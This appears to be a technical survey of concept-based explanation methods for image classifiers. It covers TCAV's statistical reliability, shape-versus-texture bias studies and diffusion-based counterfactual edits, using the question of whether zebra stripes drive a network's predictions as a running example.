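Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers, comparing the CAVs of related concepts and plotting spatial norms, in addition to the usual checks of accuracy and significance. Almost none of the earlier CAV studies they reviewed had taken these extra steps, apart from some that tested more than one layer.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it cannot rule out |
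|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new pictures | a CAV that does not separate the concept images | a CAV that relies on noise or on a companion of the concept |
| Several layers | a conclusion that depends on one layer | misleading concept images, which can affect every layer |
| Similarity to related CAVs | overlap with concepts the user thought of | overlap with anything else, or a small overlap that matters |
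| Spatial norms | a CAV tied to one part of the image | confounding with something that appears in the same place |
| Classifier and averages | a result that depends on how the CAV was computed | an error that both methods share |

For the similarity check, it helps to compare CAVs trained with different random pictures, as Nicolson and colleagues did for ImageNet.

Nicolson and colleagues tried the checks on a ResNet-50 they had retrained to detect melanoma. With random comparison images, the CAVs for medical features were only 50% to 65% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. Their TCAV scores still looked sensible, because many were consistent across layers and irregular features scored high for melanoma, as a doctor would expect. Only the low accuracy was a clear sign of a problem. Using comparison images without the feature raised the accuracy to between 60% and 75%, but also produced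 the similar CAVs for opposite features described earlier. The researchers concluded that neither set of scores was interpretable.

The checks worked better for artefacts such as rulers and dark borders, whose CAVs were 80% to 90% accurate. The spatial norms for "dark borders" were high mainly at the top of the image, which suggested that the concept images were lopsided. Randomly flipping these images improved the CAVs' accuracy and made the scores significant at more layers, though the norms remained uneven.

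For rulers, the score was above neutral at layer3.4 and below it at layer4.2. The accuracy of the CAVs at the two layers differed by less than one percentage point, so it gave no reason to prefer either result. However, the layer4.2 score deserves less weight because it comes from the kind of all-or-nothing last layer that Nicolson and colleagues left out of their ImageNet tests.

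## Repeating the same test: chance and significance

Even with the same layer and concept images, a user can get a different TCAV score the next time, because new random images tilt the CAV. This table gives the sensitivities of the four zebra photographs from the worked example for the original CAV and for tilts of 13 and 16 degrees.

| Zebra photograph | CAV (0.6, 0.8) | CAV (0.4, 0.917) | CAV (0.35, 0.937) |
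|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| B | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| C | −0.14 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| D | 2.00 | 1.72 | 1.64 |
| TCAV score | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The first tilt lowers the score to 0.5 because B's sensitivity becomes negative. Tilting three more degrees makes C's sensitivity positive and brings the score back to 0.75. Two runs can therefore produce the same score even when different photographs have positive sensitivities.

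### How many random images are enough?

Wenkmann and Garreau hold the concept images fixed and study how much the CAV varies as the number of random images, $N$, grows. They measure this variability by adding up the variances of the CAV's entries over repeated draws of random images. They prove that, for CAVs from logistic regression, the total shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ under some technical conditions. One condition is that there are random images in every direction from the average concept image in the layer. Each sensitivity is a weighted sum of the CAV's entries, so its variance shrinks at the same rate. Ten times as many random images give a tenth of the variance, or about a third of the standard deviation.

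They tested this on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with three texture concepts and between 10 and 300 random images, computing 50 CAVs at each size and repeating the experiment ten times. They then fitted curves of the form $a/N + b$, where $b$ is the variance that remains however large $N$ gets. These are the results for one of the two layers:

| How the CAV was computed | Fitted variance of the CAV | Fall from 10 to 300 images | Spread left in the TCAV score |
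|---|---|---|---|
| Averages | 7.24/N + 0.011 | 95% | 0.02 |
| Logistic regression | 7.71/N + 0.100 | 86% | 0.04 |
| Support vector machine | 3.01/N + 0.488 | 37% | 0.06 |

If variance followed a pure $1/N$ law, it would fall by 97%. Wenkmann and Garreau conclude that all the methods roughly follow this law, but that overstates the fit for the support vector machine, the default in the original TCAV code. Its variance hardly falls after the first few dozen images, perhaps partly because of randomness in the training itself, which more images do not remove.

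### Photographs on the borderline

The last column of the table gives the standard deviation that the fitted curves predict for the TCAV score at very large $N$. In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, the variance of the score levelled off even where the CAV kept getting steadier. They attribute this to borderline photographs, whose sensitivity is close to zero.

Suppose the CAV in the example approached (0.447, 0.894), which is at right angles to B's gradient, as the user added random images. B's sensitivity would approach zero, but in each run it would be equally likely to be slightly positive or slightly negative. The score would keep switching between 0.75 and 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.125, however many images the user collected.

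Few photographs can lie exactly on the borderline. One close to it will eventually settle, but this can take a long time, because a photograph with a tenth of the sensitivity needs about a hundred times as many random images. In the table, the methods with the least settled CAVs also have the least settled scores, which suggests a second cause.

The remaining spread in this network is fairly small, at 0.02 to 0.06. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a user might get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, but such a gap would be rare here. Early runs with ten random images would vary more.

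For a stable CAV, for example to remove a shortcut from a network, they recommend using averages and as many random images as possible in one run. For a stable TCAV score, they instead recommend dividing the images among several runs and averaging the scores, because averaging $s$ independent scores divides the variance by $s$.

### A smoother count

The smoother score that Schnoor and colleagues propose, α-TCAV, avoids these jumps by replacing the sign count with a curve:

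$$\text{TCAV}(\alpha) = \frac{1}{|X_k|} \sum_{x \in X_k} \Phi\big(\alpha\, S_{C,k,l}(x)\big)$$

Here $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a number drawn from the standard bell curve is below $t$. It is 0.5 at $t = 0$, 0.84 at 1 and 0.98 at 2. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how steeply a photograph's contribution rises with its sensitivity. For the four zebras, the 13-degree tilt has these effects:

| Steepness | Score with (0.6, 0.8) | Score with (0.4, 0.917) |
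|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| α = 10 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| α = 100 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Sign count | 0.75 | 0.5 |

A very small $\alpha$ gives every concept a score of 0.5, which is perfectly stable but useless, so $\alpha$ cannot be chosen for stability alone. Schnoor and colleagues set $\alpha$ separately for each photograph, using the standard deviation $\tau$ of its sensitivity over repeated draws. With $\alpha = 1/\tau$, a photograph with sensitivity $S$ contributes $\Phi(S/\tau)$ to the score. Under their assumptions, this is the probability that its sensitivity would be positive if the noise were averaged away. For example, a photograph with $S = 0.04$ and $\tau = 0.04$ contributes 0.84, whereas it counts as 1 in the sign count.

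With this setting, the score measures how sure the user can be of the signs rather than the size of the effects. For example, a sensitivity of 0.001 with a noise level of 0.0001 contributes almost exactly 1. As the number of pictures grows, the noise shrinks and the score approaches the ordinary sign count.

### One CAV or many

Schnoor and colleagues also argue against splitting the pictures among many CAVs. Suppose a photograph's true sensitivity is twice the noise level of a CAV trained on all the pictures. That CAV gives a positive sensitivity 98% of the time. A CAV trained on a tenth of the pictures has about 3.2 times the noise, so it gives a positive sensitivity only 74% of the time. Averaging over ten such CAVs gives a steadier result, but it is centred on 0.74, which makes a clear case look doubtful.

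If the CAVs come from averages and the batches are equal in size, the mean of the ten small CAVs is the CAV from all the pictures. The scatter among them adds noise but no information about the direction. With a suitable $\alpha$, a single CAV gives the same expected score as the ten batches, and Schnoor and colleagues prove that the variance of this score is never larger. For a photograph with a true sensitivity of zero, the variance is about a third smaller. The proof assumes that activations are normally distributed and that the noise level is known, but in practice users have to estimate the noise level.

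This recommendation does not conflict with the advice to average several runs, because the two concern different scores. With the sign count, splitting lowers the variance but pulls the result towards 0.5. With the smooth curve, splitting is unnecessary. However, a user with only one CAV has no repeated runs for the usual t-test and has to estimate the uncertainty from the variation among the pictures.

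Schnoor and colleagues ran their bird experiments on ten attributes, ten classes and three versions of the network, using 40, 160 or 400 pictures. For each combination, they drew the pictures 250 times and compared their own scores with the sign count and with the average over five batches. For every number of pictures, the smooth score designed to imitate the batches varied least, and the plain sign count varied most. But smoothing hardly changed the ranking of the concepts, so it adds little for someone who only wants to know which concept scores highest.

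### When every run scores 0 or 1

When only a weighted sum separates a layer from the logit, the gradient at that layer is the same for every photograph, as shown earlier. Each CAV therefore gives a score of either 0 or 1, so repeated runs have an unusual meaning at this layer.

Aslam and colleagues point out that this result applies after the average pooling in ResNet, Inception and DenseNet. Dropout makes no difference because it randomly switches off activations only during training. The result does not apply if a nonlinear step comes between the layer and the logit. The text classifier they tested has such a step, so they used a later layer. The score must also use the logit, because the gradient of a class's probability depends on the probabilities of all the classes, which differ between photographs.

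An average over runs at such a layer is easy to misread. In one of their tests, an Inception-v3 classified hair colour in portraits, and the concept was "necktie". At the last layer before pooling, 30 support vector machine CAVs gave an average score of 0.533 with a standard deviation of 0.507. Sixteen scores of 1 and 14 scores of 0 would produce these figures. The average therefore means that 53% of the CAVs pointed one way, not that 53% of the photographs did.

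Aslam and colleagues use the last layer as a fast substitute for earlier ones. They measure agreement as 1 minus the average difference between the scores at the two layers. On ImageNet, they tested stripes in several animal classes, including zebras, lions, leopards and tigers. These are the agreements with the last layer in a ResNet-50:

| Layer | CAVs from averages | CAVs from a support vector machine |
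|---|---|---|
| layer4.2 | 1.000 | 0.950 |
| layer4.1 | 0.662 | 0.932 |
| layer4.0 | 0.631 | 0.795 |
| layer3.5 | 0.352 | 0.540 |
| layer3.4 | 0.244 | 0.443 |

The perfect agreement at layer4.2 is expected. Only average pooling separates that layer from the last one, and pooling is a weighted sum, so CAVs from the averages of the same pictures must give the same sensitivity at both. At layer3.4, an agreement of 0.244 means the scores differ by 0.756 on average, which will often reverse the conclusion. For this reason, Aslam and colleagues recommend the support vector machine for ImageNet. Since the substitute saved only 13% to 32% of the running time in their tests on portraits, computing the score at the intended layer seems better for a one-off analysis.

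### A tiny difference with a large t

The original test asks whether the average score over many runs differs from 0.5. Suppose the average is 0.52 and the standard deviation between runs is 0.05. With ten runs,

$$t = \frac{0.52 - 0.5}{0.05/\sqrt{10}} \approx 1.3$$

A neutral concept would score at least this far from 0.5 about 24% of the time, so the score is not significant. With the 500 runs that Kim and colleagues typically used, $t$ is about 8.9 and the score is highly significant, even though the network, concept and average score are the same. In this example, 27 runs are enough for significance at the usual 0.05 threshold.

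A confidence interval is more informative than a significance marker because it also shows how far the score could plausibly be from the neutral value of 0.5. Ten runs give a 95% interval of about 0.48 to 0.56, and 500 runs give 0.516 to 0.524. The interval from 500 runs excludes 0.5, but it also excludes any score far from 0.5.

The t-test also assumes that the scores are roughly normally distributed. Li advises users to check this assumption and to use another kind of test if it fails. It must fail at the last layer, because every score there is 0 or 1. If all the runs agree, their standard deviation is zero and computing $t$ involves dividing by zero. Counting the runs that scored 1 would be simpler at this layer. Ten out of ten runs would agree by chance only 0.2% of the time, if the runs are independent.

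### Five hundred runs with the same striped pictures

The runs are only partly independent. Each uses new random images, but all use the same concept images, so any peculiarity of those images affects every run in the same direction. For example, if 20 of the 50 striped pictures show cloth, all 500 CAVs are biased towards cloth.

Let $\sigma_c$ be the typical error in the score from the choice of concept images and $\sigma_r$ the error from the random images in one run. After $n$ runs, the uncertainty of the average is

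$$\sqrt{\sigma_c^2 + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{n}}$$

The t-test includes only the second term. If $\sigma_c$ were 0.03 in the example above, the uncertainty after 500 runs would be about 0.030 instead of 0.002, and $t$ would be 0.7 instead of 8.9. More runs would barely reduce this uncertainty.

Using the same 50 concept images in every run is reasonable if the claim is only about the direction those images define. If the claim is about stripes in general, the test leaves out the error from the choice of concept images, which may be large. For CAVs computed from averages, Schnoor and colleagues show that the variance has one part for each group of images, and each part shrinks as its own group grows. With 50 images in each group and equal variety, half the variance comes from the concept images. Redrawing both groups in every run would include it.

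The random images can overlap too. If a user draws 50 random images for each of 500 runs from a pool of 1,000, each image appears in 25 runs on average. The runs then share some of their errors, so they provide less information than the t-test assumes.

### Testing against 0.5 or against random CAVs

Nicolson and colleagues compare the concept's scores with those of random CAVs, which they train to separate one set of random images from another. They train 30 CAVs per concept and use Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups of scores to vary by different amounts, with a p-value below 0.01 required for significance. The average random score is often very close to 0.5, so comparing the concept's scores with 0.5 instead usually makes little difference.

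Sensitivities of exactly zero count as not positive, so having many of them lowers the score. If a fifth of the photographs had a gradient of zero, random CAVs would average 0.4. Given enough runs, a meaningless concept's score would then differ significantly from 0.5, but not from the scores of random CAVs. Comparing a concept with random CAVs is therefore safer than comparing it with 0.5.

However, both tests compare averages, which can be misleading because random CAVs vary so much. Suppose 30 runs for a concept have an average score of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.05, while 30 random CAVs average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25. Welch's test gives $t \approx 4.3$, a highly significant result. Yet if the random scores were normally distributed, about 42% of them would be at least as far from 0.5 as the concept's average. The concept's scores are close together partly because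 every run uses the same concept images. A fixed set of random pictures, tested as a concept, could produce a similar cluster away from 0.5.

The permutation test of Pfau and colleagues avoids this problem by comparing the concept's score with the individual random scores. The program shuffles the labels of the concept and comparison images, trains a CAV on the shuffled labels and records its score. It repeats this typically 500 times. The p-value is the fraction of shuffled CAVs whose scores are at least as far from neutral as the real CAV's score. In the example above, it would be about 0.42.

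Pfau and colleagues' apron and shark controls, described earlier, support the stricter test. Every TCAV result was significant under the t-test, but under the permutation test, which they applied to their own score, only 5% of the apron results were significant before any correction. That is the rate expected at a threshold of 0.05 if colour is irrelevant. For sharks the rate was 13%, so either the test is still somewhat too lenient or a few textures do affect the shark output. Pfau and colleagues say the t-test fails because the random scores are not normally distributed and the test underestimates their variance.

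### Many concepts at once

A sound test with a threshold of 0.05 passes one irrelevant concept in 20 on average. Someone who tests 20 irrelevant concepts has a 64% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent. The number of tests grows quickly when each concept is tested for several classes and layers. Testing 16 concepts for six classes at eight layers takes 768 tests. With a threshold of 0.01, about eight would pass by chance even if none of the concepts mattered.

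With the Bonferroni correction, each of 768 tests would need a p-value below about 0.00007 to keep the overall significance level at 0.05. Kim and colleagues divided the threshold by only two, although their paper covers many more combinations of concepts, classes and layers. They also show only results that passed the test, so readers cannot tell how many failed. Li recommends dividing by the number of concepts, but skips the correction in the zebra example because it has only a few random datasets. The correction depends on the number of hypotheses, not the number of runs for each, so having few datasets is not a good reason to skip it.

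A stricter threshold does not fix a test that gives wrong p-values. In Pfau and colleagues' controls, the t-test's false positive rate was still 100% after correction, and more runs would have made the p-values even smaller. For the permutation test, 500 shuffles are too few to measure a probability as small as 0.0005, the corrected threshold for 100 hypotheses.

### Repeatable and wrong

Aslam and colleagues count low p-values as an advantage of computing CAVs from averages. On ImageNet, the standard deviation between runs in ResNet-50 was 0.047 with averages and 0.134 with a support vector machine. In Inception-v3, it was 0.040 with averages and 0.120 with a support vector machine. Averages also gave lower mean p-values. This is good evidence that averages give more repeatable scores, but a method can be repeatable because it makes the same error each time.

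In the extreme case of the coloured bars, the red bars were mostly horizontal, so a CAV computed from averages pointed partly towards "horizontal". New pictures from the same collection would have the same imbalance, and nearly every run would give a score of 1.0 for a network that ignores colour. That result would pass the t-test, the comparison with random CAVs and the Bonferroni correction. A permutation test would not detect the error either, because shuffling the labels breaks the link with orientation as well as the link with colour. Significance is evidence that a score will recur when the random images change, but it does not show what causes the score.

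More data can even make such an error easier to see. In the bird experiments, Schnoor and colleagues compared the scores with those from the direction described earlier, which gives each species equal weight. As the number of pictures grew from 40 to 400, the scores became steadier, but for some of the smoothed methods the error relative to the equal-weight scores rose slightly, because the random noise had shrunk while the difference between the two directions remained.

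## Editing ImageNet images to test a concept's effect

Changing the photographs is a more direct way to test whether a network's prediction depends on stripes. Repeating a TCAV test can't show this, because every run leaves the photographs unchanged. The best-known experiments that change the photographs test whether ImageNet classifiers depend on texture, which includes stripes, fur, skin and bark.

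### A cat with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs) on images whose shape and texture suggest different categories. They made the images with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. From 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, they made 1,280 images in 16 categories, such as cat, elephant and clock. All four networks tested had classified every source picture correctly.

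A ResNet-50 assigned a 64% probability to "Indian elephant" for an image with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and nearly always classified it by shape.

| Viewer | Answers matching the shape | Answers matching the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
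| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

These percentages leave out every answer that matched neither cue. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), convolutional networks could choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. On average, they named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%, so about three quarters of their answers matched neither. The ratio is also the same for a network that names the shape 8% of the time and the texture 2% of the time as for one that names them 80% and 20% of the time.

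The preference for texture is not built into the network's design. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, the share of shape answers rose from 22% to 81%.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object to the images. The elephant skin also includes colour and bits of outline, and it covers the background as well as the cat, so texture takes up more of the picture than shape does. People also answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape.

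A more basic limit is that an image with conflicting cues shows which cue has more influence on the classification, but not whether the network could classify ordinary images without it. If a network classifies a horse with painted stripes as a zebra, the stripes have outweighed whatever else in the picture suggested a horse. But an ordinary zebra photograph has both the stripes and the outline, and the outline alone might be enough for the network to recognize a zebra.

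Kim, Lee and colleagues therefore tested shape and texture in separate pictures, 6,000 in all. By their measure, a ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, where 0.5 is neutral, compared with 0.77 on the older images. The new figure may also depend on their choice of categories, which were ones that people and networks could recognise by one cue or the other.

### Damaging one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues damaged one cue at a time instead of putting cues in conflict. They took 800 ImageNet validation photographs in 16 categories, most of which a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. They cut each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape, and used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape, such as the outline of an ear. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that largely preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs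 to grey. Twenty people saw the same images for 0.2 seconds each.

The table shows how much of its original accuracy each viewer kept.

| Viewer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
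| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. They also argue that better training reduces the dependence on local shape. The two versions of ResNet-50 support this second claim, but Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that modern training also includes distortions that resemble some of the test edits.

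The comparison between shape and texture is weaker because the edits differ in strength. In a check of nearly the same settings, the smoothing filter preserved 55% and 49% of two measures of texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle preserved 21% and 15% of two measures of shape. The shuffle also added ten straight seams to the picture. A network could therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffle because the shuffle did more damage.

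Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to make the damage equal. They describe each image with a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and calculate how well these separate the 16 categories:

$$J = \frac{\text{scatter between categories}}{\text{scatter within categories}}, \qquad \text{damage} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{edited}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

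If an edit lowers $J$ from 2 to 1.5, the damage is 0.25. At equal levels of damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blur, which reduces texture, than from warping the picture, which disrupts shape. This suggests that the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

Matching the damage done by the two edits is probably not the main reason for the reversal. Before any matching, at one typical setting of each edit, ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under warping. Jiang and colleagues had replaced the shuffle with warping, which is gentler and leaves no seams, and the smoothing filter with a blur that also softens outlines. At that setting, the blur cut one measure of shape to 57%. Matching the edits by hand-designed measurements also doesn't guarantee that they remove equal amounts of what a network uses.

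The 2018 result still shows that these networks often classify images by texture when it conflicts with shape. But whether they favour texture depends on how the images are edited, so it isn't safe to describe them in general as either biased or not biased towards texture.

None of these edits isolates stripes, either. Shuffling pieces of a zebra image keeps the stripes within each piece but breaks them at the seams. Blurring erases the narrow stripes of a distant zebra but leaves the wide stripes of a near one. The results for grey images are more consistent. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, removing colour did the least harm to all ten networks. This result is averaged over many kinds of object, so it doesn't contradict the finding about red and fire engines.

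### Aeroplanes in front of buildings

Context is easier to change than texture because the object can stay as it is. In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Karl Li (2026) cut eight kinds of object out of photographs from COCO, a collection in which objects are already outlined, and pasted them onto eight kinds of background. The study used 40 ImageNet classifiers with ImageNet accuracies from 63% to 89%. Li used half of them to find the hardest pairing of each kind of object with one background, then tested the other half on new photographs.

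Accuracy fell from 50.3% with random assignments to 43.7% with the hardest one. This average drop is modest, but results differed widely between objects. The next table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when an object moves from a plain grey background to a real one. It covers the 20 classifiers used to choose the hardest assignment.

| Object | Tree | Grass | Snow | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
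| Aeroplane | −39.4 | −44.1 | −30.2 | −51.3 |
| Cat | −14.1 | −23.9 | −20.3 | −13.5 |
| Horse | −0.8 | −9.0 | −10.7 | −13.8 |
| Dog | −0.1 | +0.3 | +0.4 | −2.1 |

Backgrounds greatly affect how classifiers label aeroplanes but have little effect for dogs, so a result for one class is a poor guide to another. The edits also tended to reduce performance more in classifiers with lower ImageNet accuracy.

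Pasting leaves edges that could confuse a network on any background. As a control, Li pasted each object back onto its own photograph and excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers, out of 800, changed by more than eight. Six of the 20 test classifiers were excluded. The check measures only the net change, so ten new errors and ten new correct answers would cancel out. But the drop was about the same, 6.5 points, when all 20 were included and the baseline was the average over all backgrounds.

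Backgrounds can also help models classify images. In *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), all 35 models did better than chance on images showing only the background. Accuracy on images of the object alone varied little between black, white and noisy backdrops, so a neutral backdrop is a fairly safe control.

### Chinese characters and aprons

Some ImageNet photographs carry Chinese watermarks, and researchers already knew that networks associate these with the class "carton". *Mark My Words* (Bykov, Müller and Höhne, 2023) looked for other affected classes by adding seven random Chinese characters to each of 998 ImageNet images and comparing the logits of 20 networks on the marked and unmarked images. The characters also affected the logits for "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". In GoogLeNet, up to 285 of the 1,000 classes were sensitive to them. The paper cites an earlier measurement in which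 transparent Chinese watermarks lowered ImageNet accuracy by 10.6% on average.

The same test with Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits is a good control, because every mark had seven symbols in the same font size at a random position. Chinese characters had by far the strongest effect, whereas all four scripts should have had similar effects if the damage came from covering part of the picture. The classes that responded most to the other scripts were ones that naturally contain text, such as "web site" and "book jacket".

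The apron result complicates the earlier TCAV finding about "female" and aprons, because the 20 networks that Bykov and colleagues tested include both networks used for that finding. Comparing gender concepts would not have revealed that the apron class also responds to watermarks.

*SwordBench* (2026) adds written words to ImageNet pictures to mislead classifiers built on three newer general-purpose image models. For the chosen pairs of word and class, accuracy fell with CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from pictures paired with text, but not with DINOv2, which learns from pictures alone. The suggested explanation, that DINOv2 never learned to use written hints, is plausible, but the three models also differ in other ways.

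### Letting a generator repaint the zebra

Stripes are harder to edit than a background or a watermark. Most recent work uses diffusion models, image generators trained to remove noise from pictures. To edit a photograph, the program adds noise until some details disappear and then removes the noise step by step, while a text instruction or another signal steers the result. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, give the standard formula for the noisy picture:

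$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\, \epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the photograph, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise increases. At $\bar{\alpha}_t = 0.25$, the photograph has a weight of 0.5 and the noise a weight of 0.87. More noise makes the stripes easier to replace, but the edit is also more likely to lose the shape of the legs.

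The average change in the classifier's output between the original and edited photographs then estimates the causal concept effect, as it did for blonde hair.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) uses an AI agent for this work. The agent finds the 15 ImageNet images with the highest scores for a class, writes an instruction to change one aspect, and compares the scores before and after the edit. A drawback of using the highest-scoring images is that they may contain so much evidence for the class that removing one cue hardly changes the score.

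Other methods search for any small change that alters the classifier's prediction. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) uses an explanation of the original prediction to choose which region to edit, and the classifier's gradient to steer the edit. This can reveal a cue that nobody had thought of, but it is a poor test of a named concept. As Oueslati and colleagues explain, the smallest change that flips a prediction is often noise that people can't see. Using a generator makes such noise less likely, but the gradient still pushes the edit toward whatever changes the output, whether or not that is the concept.

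Much of this research uses faces or other narrow image collections, which are easier to generate accurately. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024), for example, measures how editing each attribute changes a classifier's score in several separate domains.

| Work | What steers the edit | Images |
|---|---|---|
| *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* | text instructions | ImageNet |
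| *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* | the classifier's gradient, within a chosen region | ImageNet and celebrity faces |
| *Explaining in Diffusion* | text describing an attribute | pets, birds, wild cats, retinal scans and other narrow domains |
| Oueslati and colleagues | concepts that the user switches on or off | benchmarks such as celebrity faces |
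| Bjøru and colleagues | an assumed causal model of the concepts | celebrity faces |

Success on faces is weak evidence that a method can remove stripes from a zebra half hidden by grass.

### When the edit changes something else

A generator asked to remove stripes may also shorten the mane, brighten the grass or turn the zebra into a horse. *Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling* (2026) tests for this in two ways. A model that reads images checks whether each concept on a list has the value it should have, and a separate measure compares the edited picture with the original. Both are necessary, because an edit that changed nothing would get a perfect similarity score. Even together, they can miss a small change to something not on the list.

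Some bad edits will pass any automatic check. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, calls these false accepts and recommends having people inspect a sample to estimate how common they are. Suppose a fraction $\delta$ of the accepted edits are bad and the network changes its answer on a fraction $G$ of all accepted edits. The rate for the good edits alone, $\Gamma$, must then satisfy

$$\frac{G - \delta}{1 - \delta} \le \Gamma \le \frac{G}{1 - \delta}$$

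The lower limit holds if every bad edit changed the answer, and the upper limit holds if none did. With $G = 0.30$ and $\delta = 0.10$, the true rate is between 0.22 and 0.33. If only 10% of the answers had changed, the bad edits could account for all of the changes.

Alavi's own experiments show that the quality of edits matters. On five of six benchmarks, retraining networks on generated edits made them less dependent on misleading cues than ordinary training did, but exact edits worked better. The benchmarks include small collections such as Waterbirds, which contains images of birds against land and water.

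Even a perfect edit can produce an unfamiliar picture. The network was probably never trained on a zebra with a plain coat, so its "zebra" logit might fall because the animal looks odd. The new top class can help explain the drop. If it is "sorrel", ImageNet's class for chestnut horses, the network has probably responded sensibly to a horse-like animal without stripes. An unrelated class such as "jigsaw puzzle" would suggest that the logit fell because the picture was unfamiliar.

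A zebra's stripes can also be edited out in several ways. The coat could be white, black, brown or the average grey of the stripes, and each version may give a different effect. A researcher should therefore report the results separately or say in advance which coat the claim is about.

Some concepts can't be removed without changing others. Visible stripes require contrast, so removing the contrast from an animal's coat also removes its stripes. In an apron photograph, changing whether the person looks female means changing the face and perhaps the hair, build and clothes. A causal model like the one Bjøru and colleagues use can account for such links, but the result then depends on the model being right. For aprons, it may be better to test the effect of long hair or a particular kind of dress than the effect of "female".

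### A test for "stripes drive zebra predictions"

Researchers need to set a minimum effect size for the claim before they look at the results. For example, the claim could be that removing a zebra's stripes lowers the "zebra" logit in a given ResNet-50 by an average of at least 2 more than repainting them does. If another class's logit stays the same, a fall of 2 in the "zebra" logit divides the odds of "zebra" against that class by about 7.4.

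1. **Compute the score.** Collect about 100 zebra photographs that the network did not see in training. ImageNet's validation set has only 50, so the rest must come from elsewhere. Compute TCAV scores at several layers, using striped and plain versions of the same kinds of object as concept and comparison images, and test the scores against CAVs trained on shuffled labels.
2. **Make matched edits.** Outline each zebra and repaint only its coat, with a generator that has no access to the network under test. Paste the original background back afterwards. Make the four edited versions in the table below.
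3. **Check the size of the control edit.** The main control replaces the zebra's stripes with different zebra stripes. Alavi calls this kind of control a same-operation placebo: the generator does the same job in the same place, but the concept stays.
4. **Inspect the edits.** Ask people who don't know the network's answers to look for changes in the animal's shape, head or legs. If they find no bad edits in a random sample of 100, the rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence.
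5. **Measure the effect.** For each photograph, subtract the logit of the plain version from that of the restriped version, and average the differences. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole photographs, since all versions of one photograph share its peculiarities.

Whether two edits are of "equal size" in step 3 depends on how size is measured. Suppose half the coat is black (0) and half is white (1). Painting it mid-grey changes every pixel by 0.5. Painting on new, unrelated stripes changes half the pixels by 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. The average change is 0.5 for both edits, but the average squared change is 0.25 for the grey coat and 0.5 for the new stripes. The control edit is therefore larger by the second measure, so a bigger drop for the grey coat would be hard to attribute to the size of the edit.

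Here are invented results:

| Version | Average "zebra" logit | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.0 | – |
| Passed through the generator with no change requested | 14.8 | traces left by the generator |
| New zebra stripes | 14.2 | repainting the coat |
| Irregular black and white patches | 12.0 | contrast and bold patterns in general |
| Plain grey coat | 9.2 | – |

Comparing the plain coat with the original gives an effect of 5.8 points, but comparing it with the new stripes is fairer and gives 5.0. The patches recover 2.8 of those 5.0 points, so more than half of the effect comes from having any bold black and white pattern, and the remaining 2.2 points are specific to stripes.

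The logit is a better measure here than the predicted class. In Alavi's mathematical model, two cues can jointly outweigh the real object even though changing either one alone leaves the answer the same. Stripes and savannah could be two such cues for zebras. Repeating the edits against a plain grey backdrop would show how much the stripes matter without the savannah. Painting stripes on horses would test whether stripes are sufficient for the answer "zebra", not whether they are necessary.

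The whole procedure should also be tested on a network when we already know which features it uses. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) provides one, a classifier that distinguishes zebras from horses and learned to rely only on a watermark planted in the zebra pictures. Without the watermark, it classified every animal as a horse. Removing stripes should change its output no more than the control edit does. If the measured effect of stripes is large, the edits are at fault.

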